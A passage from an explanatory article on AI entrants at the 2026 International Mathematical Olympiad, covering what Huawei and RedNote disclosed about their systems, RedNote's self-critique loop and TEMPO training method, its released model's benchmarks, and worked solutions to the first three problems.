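| Huawei (Celia) | 42 | Press item quoting the IMO's president | IMO invitation; two days of competition |
| RedNote (dots-note-3.0) | 42 | RedNote's statement and Chinese press reports | Problems after each day's exam; deadline; no human intervention; Python allowed |
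| NVIDIA (Nemotron system) | 30 | NVIDIA's technical paper | 4.5 hours per day; no external tools or internet |

The list of known entrants is probably incomplete. When AFP reported the two perfect scores, it called Huawei and RedNote the first AI laboratories to announce results and expected that others might follow. It remains unclear whether Google, OpenAI or ByteDance, which all reported results on the 2025 problems, submitted anything for official marking in 2026. OpenAI's offer of free ChatGPT Pro subscriptions to the gold medallists doesn't show that it entered a model. A company that entered and did badly would also have had little reason to announce it. Two perfect scores among three known entrants therefore can't be used to estimate how AI systems in general did under official marking.

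## What Huawei has disclosed about Celia

Huawei's announcement of its 42 points contains one sentence about the abilities behind the score and no technical detail. More specific accounts come from a press article that names no source and from a promotional text about a physics contest.

### The assistant and the competition agent

Celia, called Xiaoyi (小艺) in Chinese, is the AI assistant on Huawei's devices, including phones, watches, cars and speakers. It answers questions, helps with writing, reads documents and writes code, according to a report by the technology site ITHome, 网易's *华为AI取得新突破，小艺满分摘得2026年IMO 2026金牌* (2026). It also connects users to other companies' services on HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. To do this, it interprets a request, looks for a matching service in a library of "Skills" that developers contribute to, and runs it on a suitable device, according to ITBear's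 *华为小艺斩获IMO2026满分金牌 彰显AI在复杂数学求解领域新突破* (2026).

中华网's press item of 21 July calls the contest entrant the "Xiaoyi AI competition Agent". 钟 writes that it was an agent system optimised for contests, not a general-purpose model. Huawei's device cloud services account announced the result the next day and credited the gold medal to "Huawei Xiaoyi". The assistant on Huawei phones probably didn't solve the six problems, though the announcement could easily give that impression. Huawei hasn't explained how the agent and the assistant are connected, and they may share a model, some software or little more than a name.

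### The model and the hardware

Huawei hasn't said which model the competition agent used or which chips it ran on. An obvious candidate for the model is openPangu 2.0 Pro, an open model from Huawei's Pangu series. NetEase's report mentions it in connection with a different product, Xiaoyi Claw, which Huawei connected to the model in June to make it better at carrying out tasks on HarmonyOS. The same passage describes openPangu 2.0 as well suited to Huawei's Ascend AI chips, each of which can reportedly process up to twice as much with it as with other leading open models.

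Daily News' *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* says the agent ran on openPangu 2.0 Pro, a model with 505 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active at a time. It also treats the medal as evidence that advanced AI can run entirely without Nvidia hardware. It cites no source for any of this. The claim may be true, since Huawei has good reason to use its own model and chips, but the only known facts are that Huawei won the medal in July and had put openPangu into another Xiaoyi product in June.

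### The four abilities Huawei named

Huawei said the result marked breakthroughs in modelling complex problems, long-range reasoning, coordinating tools and strict verification. 中华网 had published almost the same sentence the evening before, so its report was probably based on Huawei's press material.

钟's article of 22 July adds details about modelling, reasoning and tools, and treats verification as part of reasoning, but attributes none of these details to Huawei. The only statement it credits to the company is that parts of the agent's technology are on trial in education and scientific computing. The article also dates the gold medal to 21 July, the day of the press item, although the exams took place on 15 and 16 July. This suggests that 钟 was working from press material. The added details could come from a Huawei briefing or be a guess at what the company's phrases mean.

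**Problem modelling.** In 钟's account, the agent turns a problem stated in ordinary language into a formal representation. For Problem 4, the game with a paper triangle, it would have to define a position, the allowed cuts and when the player who cuts has won. If a problem is about two different whole numbers and the representation omits the condition that they differ, the agent may give a flawless proof of the wrong statement.

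"Formal representation" could mean a statement in Lean or just a set of definitions and equations. If the agent used Lean, software could check its proofs, but the translation into Lean would be a weak point, as AlphaProof's automatic translation was. The agent would also have had to turn its Lean proofs into prose for the coordinators. The looser meaning seems more likely, because Huawei would probably have advertised computer-checked proofs if it had any.

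**Long-range reasoning** is the ability to carry an argument through many dependent steps. 钟 describes an engine that makes multi-step deductions and goes back to check intermediate results. Such checks matter because small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If it finds and repairs nine in ten of its errors, its chance of finishing with none left rises to about 90%. Checking individual steps can still miss an incomplete proof, such as one that is correct in every line but covers only even numbers when the problem asks about all whole numbers.

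**Tool use.** Huawei's statement mentions coordinating tools, so the agent presumably had some. Only 钟 names any, giving symbolic computation and geometric drawing as examples. Symbolic computation is exact algebra done by software. To prove that three points lie on a line, for example, an agent can give every point coordinates, which turns the claim into an equation between polynomials. Software can then expand both sides without the sign errors a language model might make. A drawing program can help the agent find claims worth trying to prove. If three points line up in a hundred random versions of a figure, they may always do so, but the agent still needs a proof.

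Huawei hasn't said whether its agent's tools included a programming language, as RedNote's did, or access to the internet.

Huawei does not indicate what carried out the strict verification it mentions. It could have been a language model that read finished proofs, a proof checker such as Lean, or a program that tested claims on small cases. These methods differ greatly in reliability. A Lean check is close to conclusive if the problem has been stated correctly in Lean, while a test on small cases can only expose false claims. Language models that grade proofs can be too generous. Moshkov and colleagues report that, at the contest deadline, NVIDIA's internal verifier gave its system's proofs about 32 points, two more than the coordinators gave them.

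All six proofs Celia submitted earned full marks, so whatever checking took place did not let a faulty proof through. Six proofs are too few to estimate how often it would let one through. The score also doesn't show how many correct proofs the checking rejected, and any such rejections would have slowed the agent.

### A second contest, in physics

千龙网's *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026), published on 30 July, gives the fullest description of Celia's methods. It is a promotional text about the International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), where Celia scored 28.6 out of 30 on the theory paper. Celia worked on the same three long problems as the students and was marked under the official criteria. The text quotes the IPhO secretariat as calling the performance "a historic milestone".

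According to this text, Celia relied on three techniques. It converted diagrams into physical conditions that it could calculate with. It checked each step of a derivation and corrected earlier work when it found a contradiction. It also used symbolic computation for the algebra, which supposedly guaranteed "zero error" in the results. The "zero error" claim is advertising, and Celia lost 1.4 points. Exact software does not make slips in algebra, but it will still produce a wrong result if the model gives it the wrong formula.

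Reading diagrams would have helped little at the IMO because the organisers supplied the problems as LaTeX text. The other two techniques resemble those 钟 described for the mathematics agent, which makes that account somewhat more credible. But they are common in such systems, and 千龙网's text does not establish that the same agent took part in both contests.

The text also quotes the unnamed head of research and development on the Celia team as saying that the aim was to explore what AI can do on complex scientific problems, and was never to beat humans in an exam. Huawei planned to build the physics system's architecture into Celia and open it to users gradually through app updates. Users would then be able to derive formulas, verify theories and analyse complicated charts. This was still a plan at the end of July, two weeks after the IMO exams, so the Celia on people's phones that month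 was probably not the system that entered either contest.

### What Huawei has left out

Huawei does not appear to have published the competition agent's six proofs or a technical paper on the agent. It has disclosed almost nothing that a specialist would want to know, though it may have said more in talks later in the year.

Celia's proofs would be the easiest thing for Huawei to release. Without them, mathematicians can't tell whether Celia solved Problem 3 with one neat idea or twenty pages of cases, whether an argument relied on heavy computer algebra, or whether it resembles a known solution. RedNote's proofs are public, and 机器之心 was able to report a Chinese olympiad medallist's comments on one of them. Any comparison of how AI systems approached the 2026 problems has to leave Celia out.

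Outsiders cannot tell how much of the score is due to the model and how much to the harness without knowing the model's identity and size. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a harness that makes a model review and revise its solutions over several sessions. With this harness, Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion parameters, earned full marks on the 2026 IMO problems, though the contest's coordinators did not grade its solutions. It also earned full marks on that year's physics and informatics olympiads. A company could therefore reach 42 points with a model that it had not trained. Nothing suggests that Huawei did so, but its score alone is not evidence that openPangu, or any other Huawei model, is among the best in mathematics.

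The score suggests that the model was strong, whoever made it. *AutoFyn Technical Report* describes tests in which models below the top level did not solve Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs, with either of the two harnesses, so a good harness did not make up for a weaker model on that problem.

Huawei has not said how it trained Celia, so it is unclear what "competition agent" means. Huawei might have spent months on reinforcement learning with olympiad problems, or just given the agent a page of instructions and a suitable set of tools. It hasn't published even a brief outline like the one Google gave for its 2025 entry, so it is hard to predict how well Celia would do on a research question, or even on a university exam with a different style of problem.

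Huawei also hasn't said how many proofs the agent wrote for each problem or how it chose the ones to submit, so the score is a poor guide to the agent's reliability. The company hasn't disclosed whether it ran a single version of the agent or several in parallel.

Huawei has also not disclosed how much computation Celia used, and even a single attempt can use a lot. Moshkov and colleagues list the tokens and GPU-hours that NVIDIA's system used on each problem, and the search round that produced each submitted proof. The same figures for Celia could help show whether its 12-point lead came from a better method or from more processors. They could also help estimate the cost of offering this level of mathematics to the assistant's ordinary users, as Huawei's plans for the app would require. Until Huawei names the chips, the medal is not evidence of how well Ascend hardware performs.

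Huawei has made no known statement about human involvement. AFP reported that human intervention was banned, but it was quoting RedNote. The organisers presumably applied the same rule to every company, and there is no sign that Huawei broke it. But unlike RedNote, Huawei has not yet publicly described the conditions Celia worked under, so there is no account that a former employee or a rival could contradict.

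## What RedNote has disclosed about dots-note-3.0

RedNote has disclosed more than Huawei. It has published its six proofs and an outline of the procedure that produced them, and in August it released a related model that anyone can download. It has not released the system it used in the contest, and it doesn't seem to have published the technical report it promised.

### The laboratory and the dots3 family

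RedNote set up a research group called hi lab, short for "humane intelligence lab", in early 2025. *小红书将内部AI一级部门Dots与公司核心infra团队打通* (陈, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company created a separate AI department, Dots, which combined model development with computing infrastructure. The laboratory, which calls itself Dots Studio in public, says it started in early 2025, so it presumably counts hi lab as its beginning.

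In October, RedNote told its staff in a letter that it was combining Dots with its core infrastructure team, while hi lab would focus on long-term research. 陈 reports that RedNote described itself in the letter as a company that applies technology, and said that integrating models closely with products mattered more than model ability or computing power for its own sake. RedNote's users share advice on travel, weddings and home renovation, and since the olympiad the laboratory has talked more about tasks of that kind than about mathematics.

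网易's *刚刚，小红书开源dots3-note！IMO 42分满分同系列模型来了* (2026) reports that the laboratory had already released a text model, a program that analyses document layout and a model that interprets images. Its newer dots3 family has three variants, called note, jazz and aria. Richard Chen reported in July that note was the lightest of the three and still in beta, and that the two larger ones were meant for other uses and computing budgets. Both the contest entrant, dots-note-3.0, and the similarly named dots3-note preview, which RedNote released in August, are note models.

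### How the system wrote its proofs

dots-note-3.0 worked from the organisers' LaTeX text, reasoned in prose and ran Python code to help with the analysis. 机器之心 reports that it did not use Lean or any other formal proof system, so nobody had to translate the problems into a formal language. But no proof checker tested each step, so the system had to find its own mistakes.

RedNote has given few details of what the Python code did. On olympiad problems, a short program is useful mainly for testing a guess before trying to prove it. Suppose the guess is that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. A program can confirm this for the first million values almost at once, which makes a proof worth looking for. A guess of 12 would fail at n = 2, where n³ − n is 6. The system wrote its proofs in three stages, which the laboratory calls Proof, Verify and Refine. In the Proof stage, the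 model tries different approaches and writes several candidate proofs. For n³ − n, one candidate might factor the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1) and use the fact that one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3. Another might use the fact that n³ and n are either both even or both odd, so their difference is even. Both arguments are correct, but neither alone proves divisibility by 6.

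In the Verify stage, the model checks the candidates for missing conditions, logical jumps and loose deductions, and suggests improvements. Here it should report that the first candidate omits the factor 2 and the second omits the factor 3. In the Refine stage, the model repairs such faults and combines material from several rounds into one proof. In this case it could join the two arguments, because a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. The combined proof can then go back to Verify for another round.

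That second check matters because merging can introduce new errors. For instance, two candidates may use the same letter for different quantities or rely on assumptions that can't both hold.

The procedure is similar to Huang and Yang's loop, but RedNote doesn't appear to have published its rule for accepting a proof. It also hasn't said how many candidates the system wrote, how many rounds it ran or how much computation it used. The system submitted a short induction for Problem 3, but it's unclear how many drafts came before it.

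QbitAI treats full marks on six different problems as a sign that the system is stable, not just lucky on one of them. As with Celia, though, one perfect score is weak evidence of how often the system would achieve one.

### Recursive self-critique

The dots team calls this cycle recursive self-critique. According to 机器之心, the team regards it as a precondition for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its improved abilities to improve itself further. The team reasons that a model has to recognise what is wrong with its current answer before its next attempt can have a clear direction.

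This argument covers both improving a proof and improving the model. In the contest, the cycle improved a proof. Nothing in RedNote's account suggests that the model's parameters changed during the contest, so the model was probably no better at mathematics at the end than at the start. The model would improve only if its criticisms fed into its training.

Reasonable evidence suggests that criticism improves proofs, though most of it comes from other laboratories. RedNote doesn't seem to have published a score for dots-note-3.0 without the cycle, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 42 points depended on it. The nearest comparison is a system from the Chinese company MiniMax, described in *MaxProof* (2026). It also uses one model to write, verify and repair proofs, then chooses among the finished candidates in a tournament. It scored 35 on the 2025 IMO problems and 36 on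 the 2026 USAMO, the American national olympiad. The same model scored 27 and 26 in single attempts, according to Engineer's Codex's *Generate, Critique, Repair*.

Criticism may not account for all of the large gains of 8 and 10 points, because the full system also wrote many proofs and picked the best, which helps even without revision. To isolate the value of criticism, MiniMax or RedNote would have to compare the full cycle with a system that uses the same amount of computation on fresh attempts.

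The cycle also depends on how good the critic is. MiniMax trained its verifier to rarely accept bad proofs, and Engineer's Codex describes it as deliberately pessimistic, discarding some good proofs to avoid rewarding bad ones. RedNote has not published error rates for its own verifier.

"Precondition" is too strong as a general claim. AlphaProof improved at mathematics by training on proofs that Lean, an external checker, had confirmed, and it didn't need to criticise its own prose. The claim is more plausible for tasks without such a checker, and the dots team says it wants to work on those tasks next.

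### TEMPO

The team classifies tasks by how long they last and how easily someone can check the result. An olympiad problem is short and has expert graders, while a home renovation can last for months, involves a budget, a floor plan and several people's tastes, and has no single correct outcome. TEMPO (Test-time-scaled Value Estimation with Macro-step Policy Optimization) is the laboratory's reinforcement learning method for such long tasks.

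It addresses the problem of delayed rewards. Van Weelie (2026) explains in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* that a single attempt at a long task can take more than ten hours. If the only reward comes at the end, the training procedure has to wait for it, and the reward then gives little indication of which of the model's many actions deserve the credit.

TEMPO therefore divides an attempt into macro-steps, each containing several rounds of interaction between the model and its environment. At the end of each macro-step, the model stops acting and serves as the critic, estimating how much reward it can still expect to earn from the task (the expected remaining return). 字母榜 adds that the critic can use tools and extra reasoning time to make this estimate. Training can then adjust the model before the task ends.

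RedNote's exact formula does not seem to be public, but the standard form of this idea gives each macro-step a score of

r + V(after) − V(before)

Here r is any reward received during the macro-step and V is the critic's estimate. Suppose a model is arranging a trip and earns one point at the end if everything works. If the critic's estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 while the model compares flights, the score is 0.3, and training makes those actions more likely. If the model then books a flight that lands after the hotel's front desk has closed, the estimate might fall to 0.2. The score for that step is −0.5, and training discourages the booking without waiting for the trip to fail.

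The actor and the critic share all their parameters. 字母榜 presents this as an advantage, because the model learns to judge its work as well as to do it, and better judgments give a more reliable training signal. Sharing parameters also creates a risk that the critic will miss the actor's mistakes. If the model lacks information about the front desk, it will make the bad booking as actor and miss the mistake as critic. Training could then reinforce the mistake until the final reward corrects it.

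RedNote has published little evidence for TEMPO. It tested the method on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. TEMPO's average score was 31.5% higher than the baseline checkpoint's and 20.6% higher than that of GRPO, a widely used method that compares several complete attempts at the same task. If both figures are relative gains, GRPO improved on the baseline by about 9%. Van Weelie points out that these numbers appear only in a chart caption, with no table, count of training runs or measure of how much the results varied. The comparison could be sound, but readers can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

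字母榜 presents the olympiad medal as an early success for this general approach. The medal suggests that the model could judge its own proofs well while solving problems. It is evidence for TEMPO only if RedNote used TEMPO to train the contest model, and RedNote has not made clear in any known statement whether it did.

### The released model

RedNote released dots3-note preview under the Apache 2.0 licence on 14 August, about a month after the exams. The licence lets anyone use and modify the weights and accompanying code, including in commercial products.

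Dots Studio's *dots3-note-prev*, the laboratory's description of the model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 280 billion parameters, of which the model uses 16 billion for each token. It uses so few because it is a mixture of experts. Nearly every layer contains 256 small networks, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token, along with one that it always uses. The computation needed to generate text depends mostly on the active parameters, so the model needs little computation for its size. vLLM's *dots3-note-prev*, a guide to running the model, lists 288 billion and 17 billion instead, probably because it counts some of the extra components for images and sound.

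The model accepts text, images, video and audio, and produces text. It can process up to 512,000 tokens at once, or very roughly 390,000 English words. To limit the computation this requires, 33 of its 46 layers use only nearby text, while the other 13 select 2,048 positions from the whole context. A long context is useful in a proof cycle because the model can process the problem, several drafts and all the criticisms together.

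Even in the smaller of the model's two formats, which uses one byte per parameter, the main network alone needs about 280 gigabytes of memory, and Dots Studio recommends a machine with eight GPUs. Huawei announced the day after the release that two of its Ascend systems could also run the model, according to 每日经济新闻's *昇腾0Day适配小红书最新开源大模型dots3-note preview* (2026). The announcement does not show which chips RedNote used in July.

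RedNote published benchmark scores with the release, and van Weelie reports both wins and losses from them:

| Benchmark | Task | dots3-note preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract grid puzzles | 81.4 | Claude Opus 4.8: 72.1; Kimi K3: 60.4; GLM 5.2: 22.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games with unstated rules | 6.9 | Claude Opus 4.8: 1.5; GPT-5.5: 0.4 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 80.4 | Claude Opus 4.8: 62.2 |
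| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Working at a command line | 75.1 | Kimi K3: 88.3; GLM 5.2: 81 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing faults in real software | 61 | Claude Opus 4.8: 69.2 |
| Toolathlon Verified | Long tasks with many tools | 55.6 | Kimi K3: 76.5 |

The model is strong at abstract reasoning for its size and weaker at programming and tool use. Kimi K3, which beats it on two of these tests, has ten times as many parameters. Around half of the competitors' scores in RedNote's comparison table carry an asterisk that RedNote does not explain, so it is unclear whether they come from comparable runs. The table also leaves out GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, two stronger models that were already available.

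The lead on ARC-AGI-3 calls for caution because 6.9 out of 100 is still a low score. In the same month, NVIDIA announced that one of its agent systems had scored 100% on the benchmark, and stressed how much such results depend on the harness. NetEase carried a demonstration in which dots3-note preview cleared all six levels of a game in 320 moves. The model wrote its guesses about the rules in a file and corrected them when an experiment went wrong, a cycle much like the one it uses for proofs. However, its average score suggests that it usually fails at these games.

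RedNote also released two benchmarks of its own. One, VibeLifeBench, has 200 tasks in ten areas of daily life, such as job hunting, renting a flat and dealing with a lawsuit. 机器之心 reports that the median task covers 29 days, during which messages arrive and circumstances change, and that the full set has more than 12,000 scoring criteria. Other laboratories can use the benchmark to test RedNote's claims about long tasks, but RedNote chose which abilities it measures.

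None of the six benchmarks in the table requires a mathematical proof, so they are poor predictors of how the released model would do at the olympiad.

### The contest system and the download

RedNote entered the olympiad with a branch of dots3-note preview, not the model itself. A branch shares an origin with another model but has since developed separately, usually through further training. Van Weelie reports that the laboratory built an internal harness around the branch, and that the system generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. RedNote has not explained how the branch differs from the downloadable model, so the difference could be a few days of training on proofs or something much larger.

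Van Weelie is therefore right to object to press coverage that credits dots3-note with 42 points. The download includes neither the branch nor the harness, and nobody has shown that the downloaded model can repeat the score.

The downloadable model would probably score below 42 by itself. MiniMax's model scored 8 points lower on the 2025 problems without its search, and GLM 5.2 gained more than 11 points on the 2026 problems when testers moved it to a better harness. With a good harness, the downloadable model might come close to 42, but this is a guess because no one has tried it.

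Richard Chen reported that RedNote promised in July to open-source dots-note-3.0 "in the near future". The August release wasn't the system that the coordinators graded, so whether it kept that promise depends on how much the branch and the download differ. The release was still generous by the field's standards, and much more than Huawei has offered.

If the contest branch kept the released model's design, it had 16 billion active parameters when it wrote six perfect proofs in July. A model of that size needs little enough compute to run many times on the same problem, so the perfect score may be due in large part to the harness and test-time compute. RedNote has not disclosed how much compute the whole run used.

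RedNote said it would publish a full technical report on the model's design, training and evaluation within a week of the launch, which could settle several of these questions. It had not done so by 17 August, according to van Weelie, and Dots Studio still listed the report as "coming soon" on the model's page. No report seems to have been published since. Even a thorough report on the preview model might leave out the contest branch, which is a separate product.

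It also appears that no one has independently rerun dots3-note preview on the 2026 problems. A rerun would be feasible, since the weights are free and Huang and Yang have published the code for a similar loop, but it would require a suitable machine and experienced graders. One run would not be enough, because olympiad scores can shift with retries, small changes to prompts, and faults at the companies that host open-weight models. Cline, the maker of a coding agent, found this when testing other models on the same problems.

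RedNote released the weights a month after the exams, so the training data could also include the problems, published solutions or the contest system's own proofs. A fairer test would run the released model on olympiad problems written after 14 August, with and without a harness, and have people mark the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

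## The six problems of 2026 and the proofs AI systems wrote

The 2026 paper has one problem in geometry, two in number theory, two about games and one about an unknown function. Several characters in the problems come from Chinese history and legend, including Confucius, Mulan and the rival warlords Liu Bang and Xiang Yu. The problem statements here paraphrase the International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 Problems*. The solutions mostly follow notes that Evan Chen compiled by the day after the second exam, which combine his own work with ideas from the organisers and other solvers.

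### Problem 1: numbers on a blackboard

A blackboard holds 2026 whole numbers greater than 1, some of which may be equal. In each move, Confucius chooses two numbers m and n, both greater than 1. He replaces one with their greatest common divisor, gcd(m, n), and the other with lcm(m, n)/gcd(m, n), where lcm(m, n) is their least common multiple. He continues as long as he can. Contestants must prove that he always ends with exactly one number M greater than 1, and that M is the same whatever choices he makes.

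If the only two numbers are 12 and 18, their greatest common divisor is 6 and their least common multiple is 36, so the first move replaces them with 6 and 36/6 = 6. The second move replaces 6 and 6 with 6 and 1. Confucius then has to stop, and M is 6.

He must eventually stop if some whole-number quantity falls with every move and can't go below zero. One is the total number of prime factors on the board, counting repeats, plus the number of entries greater than 1. If m and n have no common factor greater than 1, they become 1 and mn, which keeps all the prime factors but leaves one fewer entry greater than 1. If they do have such a factor, the new numbers multiply to lcm(m, n), which is mn divided by gcd(m, n). At least one prime factor disappears, and the number of entries greater than 1 doesn't rise. For 12 and 18, the quantity falls from 8 to 6 and then to 3.

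Chen instead tracks two quantities, the number of ones on the board and the product of all the numbers. Each move either adds a 1, which then stays on the board, or reduces the product. The board has room for only 2026 ones, and the product never rises, so it can fall only finitely often. Chen's argument is quicker to write, but the single count also limits the number of moves. That count is at least 2 at the end, so a board that starts with k prime factors allows at most k + 2,024 moves.

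Confucius stops when fewer than two numbers exceed 1, so a complete proof must also rule out a board of all ones. That can't happen, because two numbers could both become 1 only if their least common multiple were 1. Chen's compressed version omits this step, and a contestant who did the same might have lost a point.

For the second part, suppose a prime p appears a times in the factorisation of m and b times in that of n, with a ≤ b. It appears a times in gcd(m, n) and b times in lcm(m, n), so it appears b − a times in the quotient. A move therefore changes the exponents (a, b) into (a, b − a). The greatest common divisor of the exponents stays the same, because any number that divides a and b also divides b − a, and any number that divides a and b − a also divides b.

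So the greatest common divisor of p's exponents across the whole board never changes. At the end, p has exponent 0 in every number except possibly M. Since the greatest common divisor of 0 and another number is that other number, the greatest common divisor of the exponents equals p's exponent in M. The starting numbers therefore determine the exponent of every prime in M, and so determine M.

With 4, 8 and 3 on the board, the exponents of 2 are 2, 3 and 0, whose greatest common divisor is 1. The exponents of 3 are 0, 0 and 1, whose greatest common divisor is also 1, so M should be 2 × 3 = 6. If Confucius starts with 4 and 8, he can reach 6 in four moves. If he starts with 4 and 3, the board becomes 1, 12 and 8, and he again reaches 6 after four more moves.

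Chen calls the process a Euclidean algorithm for 2026 numbers, after the ancient method of finding a greatest common divisor by repeated subtraction. The problem is easy once you think of tracking one prime at a time, because every later step uses a standard fact.

### Problem 2: a circle and two midpoints

In a triangle ABC, M and N are the midpoints of AB and AC. Point K lies inside both triangles BMC and ABL, and point L lies inside both triangles BNC and AKC. Angle KBA equals angle ACL, angle LBK equals angle LNC, and angle LCK equals angle BMK. Contestants must prove that OM = ON, where O is the centre of the circle through A, K and L.

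Chen gives a solution learned from Andrew Gu and Kevin Sun that relies on one theorem, the power of a point. If a line through a point P crosses a circle at Q and R, the product PQ × PR depends only on the circle's radius and the distance from P to its centre. M and N are both inside the circle AKL, so if the product is the same for both, they are equally far from the circle's centre, O.

The difficulty is that the line AB crosses this circle at A and at a second point not given in the problem. To find it, Chen extends BK to meet AC at X, and CL to meet AB at Y. Each pair of equal angles then puts four points on a circle, giving three circles: BYXC, XNLB and YMKC. Chen then shows that the circle AKL passes through E and F, the midpoints of BY and CX. That proof uses the midpoints to move a factor of one half between lengths. For example, BM × BY = BE × BA, because both are half of BA × BY.

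M is the midpoint of AB and E is the midpoint of BY, so ME is half of AY, and MA × ME is a quarter of AB × AY. Similarly, NA × NF is a quarter of AC × AX. AB × AY = AC × AX by the power of A with respect to the circle through B, Y, X and C, so MA × ME = NA × NF.

Nothing in the problem suggests E or F, and Chen's proof adds eight points to the figure altogether. Any olympiad student knows the ingredients, so the problem can look easier than it is. Four of the six British contestants scored 3 marks or fewer on it, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad.

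### Problem 3: sharing a stick

Liu Bang and Xiang Yu share a stick of length 1. Liu marks up to n points on it, and Xiang then marks up to n different points. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns claiming pieces, starting with Liu. Each wants the greatest total length. For each n, contestants must find the largest total that Liu can guarantee.

The answer is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). This is 2/3 if each player may make one mark, 4/7 for two marks and 8/15 for three, so Liu's advantage shrinks as n grows.

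In the claiming stage, each player should always take the longest piece left. Suppose the pieces, from longest to shortest, are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Liu takes x₁ first. Only two pieces are gone by his second turn, so he can take one at least as long as x₃, and on his third turn he can take one at least as long as x₅. He can thus guarantee x₁ + x₃ + x₅ + …, and Xiang can similarly guarantee x₂ + x₄ + x₆ + …. These totals add up to the whole stick, so neither player can guarantee more.

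The outcome depends mainly on the choice of cuts. Let the gap be Liu's total minus Xiang's. A full solution has to show that Liu can always make the gap at least 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), and that Xiang can always keep it from exceeding that value.

**Limiting Liu's lead.** Suppose each player has two marks and Liu divides the stick into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Xiang cuts the longest segment into 0.3 and 0.2, so each player gets one piece of each length and the gap is zero. Liu's mistake was leaving two groups of segments with the same total length.

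In Chen's general strategy, Xiang looks for two groups of segments with nearly equal totals. He lays the groups side by side and copies the cuts of each onto the other, so that the pieces match in pairs. He then halves the segments he has not used. Each player gets one piece from every matching pair, so the gap between their totals is no larger than the difference between the two groups' totals.

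Xiang can always find a small enough difference. Liu's n marks leave n + 1 segments, from which Xiang can form 2ⁿ⁺¹ groups, counting the empty one. Each group's total length lies between 0 and 1. Sorted by size, these totals have 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 gaps between neighbours. The gaps add up to at most 1, so at least one is no larger than 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). Xiang takes the two groups whose totals are separated by that gap and removes any segments they share, which leaves the difference unchanged.

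Some natural strategies for Xiang fail. In a common one that Chen describes, Xiang repeatedly takes the two longest pieces and either halves the longest or cuts from it a piece equal to the second longest. Chen's counterexample is a stick of length 31 that Liu has divided into pieces of 12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09. With four marks, Xiang should be able to keep the gap to at most 1, but every sequence of these choices leaves a gap of more than 1. Xiang does far better by matching groups of pieces, because 6.42 + 4.34 + 2.09 = 12.85, which is just 0.05 more than 12.80.

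The usual proof of Liu's guarantee starts with Liu's best division, which is in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2ⁿ. If the stick has length 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, these are the actual lengths of the segments, and the totals of any two different groups of segments differ by at least 1. But this doesn't finish the proof, because Xiang may cut the stick in a way that has nothing to do with matching groups.

Wang Qiantong, a gold medallist at the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad (CMO), told 机器之心 that human contestants usually turn the problem into one about connectivity in graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. In Chen's version, each of Liu's segments is a point, and one extra point stands for a segment of length 0. Chen pairs the final pieces in order of length, starting with the longest, so x₁ goes with x₂, x₃ with x₄ and so on. For each pair, Chen draws a line between the segments that the two pieces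 came from. The shortest piece is left over, so Chen joins its segment to the extra point.

This graph has n + 2 points but only n + 1 lines. A connected part that contains a loop has at least as many lines as points, so at least one part has no loop. In that part, the points can be coloured red and blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one. Subtracting the total length of the blue segments from that of the red gives a combination of differences such as x₁ − x₂, some with a plus sign and some with a minus. The gap is the sum of every such difference, each with a plus sign, so it is at least as large as the difference between the red and blue totals. Red and blue are different groups of Liu's segments, so their total lengths differ by at least 1, and the gap is therefore at least 1.

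According to 机器之心, dots-note-3.0 did this part differently. It started with segments whose lengths shrink by a constant factor, then proved by induction that the length Liu loses to Xiang stays below the same limit however Xiang cuts. Chen's notes contain a short induction that fits this description, though RedNote's text may arrange the steps differently.

With the stick scaled as before, Chen proves that for every k from 1 to n,

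x₂ + x₄ + … + x₂ₖ ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ⁻² + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The left side is what Xiang has after k turns. When k = n, the right side adds up to 2ⁿ − 1. That leaves Liu at least 2ⁿ of the total 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, as required.

For n = 2, the segments are 4, 2 and 1, and the case k = 1 limits Xiang's first piece to a length of at most 2. If it were longer, Liu's first piece would also be longer than 2, since Liu chose first. Both pieces would have to come from the segment of length 4, because the others are too short, but two pieces longer than 2 don't fit in it.

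The general step uses the same idea. Suppose the inequality fails for some k, and take the smallest such k. Xiang was within the limit after k − 1 turns and is over it after k, so his latest piece must be longer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The players take pieces from longest to shortest, so all 2k pieces claimed so far are longer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ and must come from the k longest segments. In every round Liu's piece is at least as long as Xiang's, so Xiang has at most half the total length of those segments. That half is exactly 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ⁻² + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is the limit, so the assumption that Xiang exceeded it is false.

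Several steps in this proof are easy to skip. Taking the smallest k matters, because a total that is too large doesn't imply that the latest piece is long. The piece must also be strictly longer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, since a piece of exactly that length could be a whole segment outside the k longest. A solution should also justify the assumption that both players take the longest piece available. Gaps like these are easy to repair, so a marker might take off one point or none for each.

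A proof that left out the strategy for Xiang would lose many points, because the induction proves only that Liu can get 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), not that a cleverer division couldn't get him more. The scores suggest that a large part of a proof earned partial credit. According to the IMO, two members of the Chinese team got 3 and 4 points on Problem 3, perhaps for proving one direction. Most of the British and Swiss contestants who did not solve it got no points.

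### Problem 4: cutting a triangle

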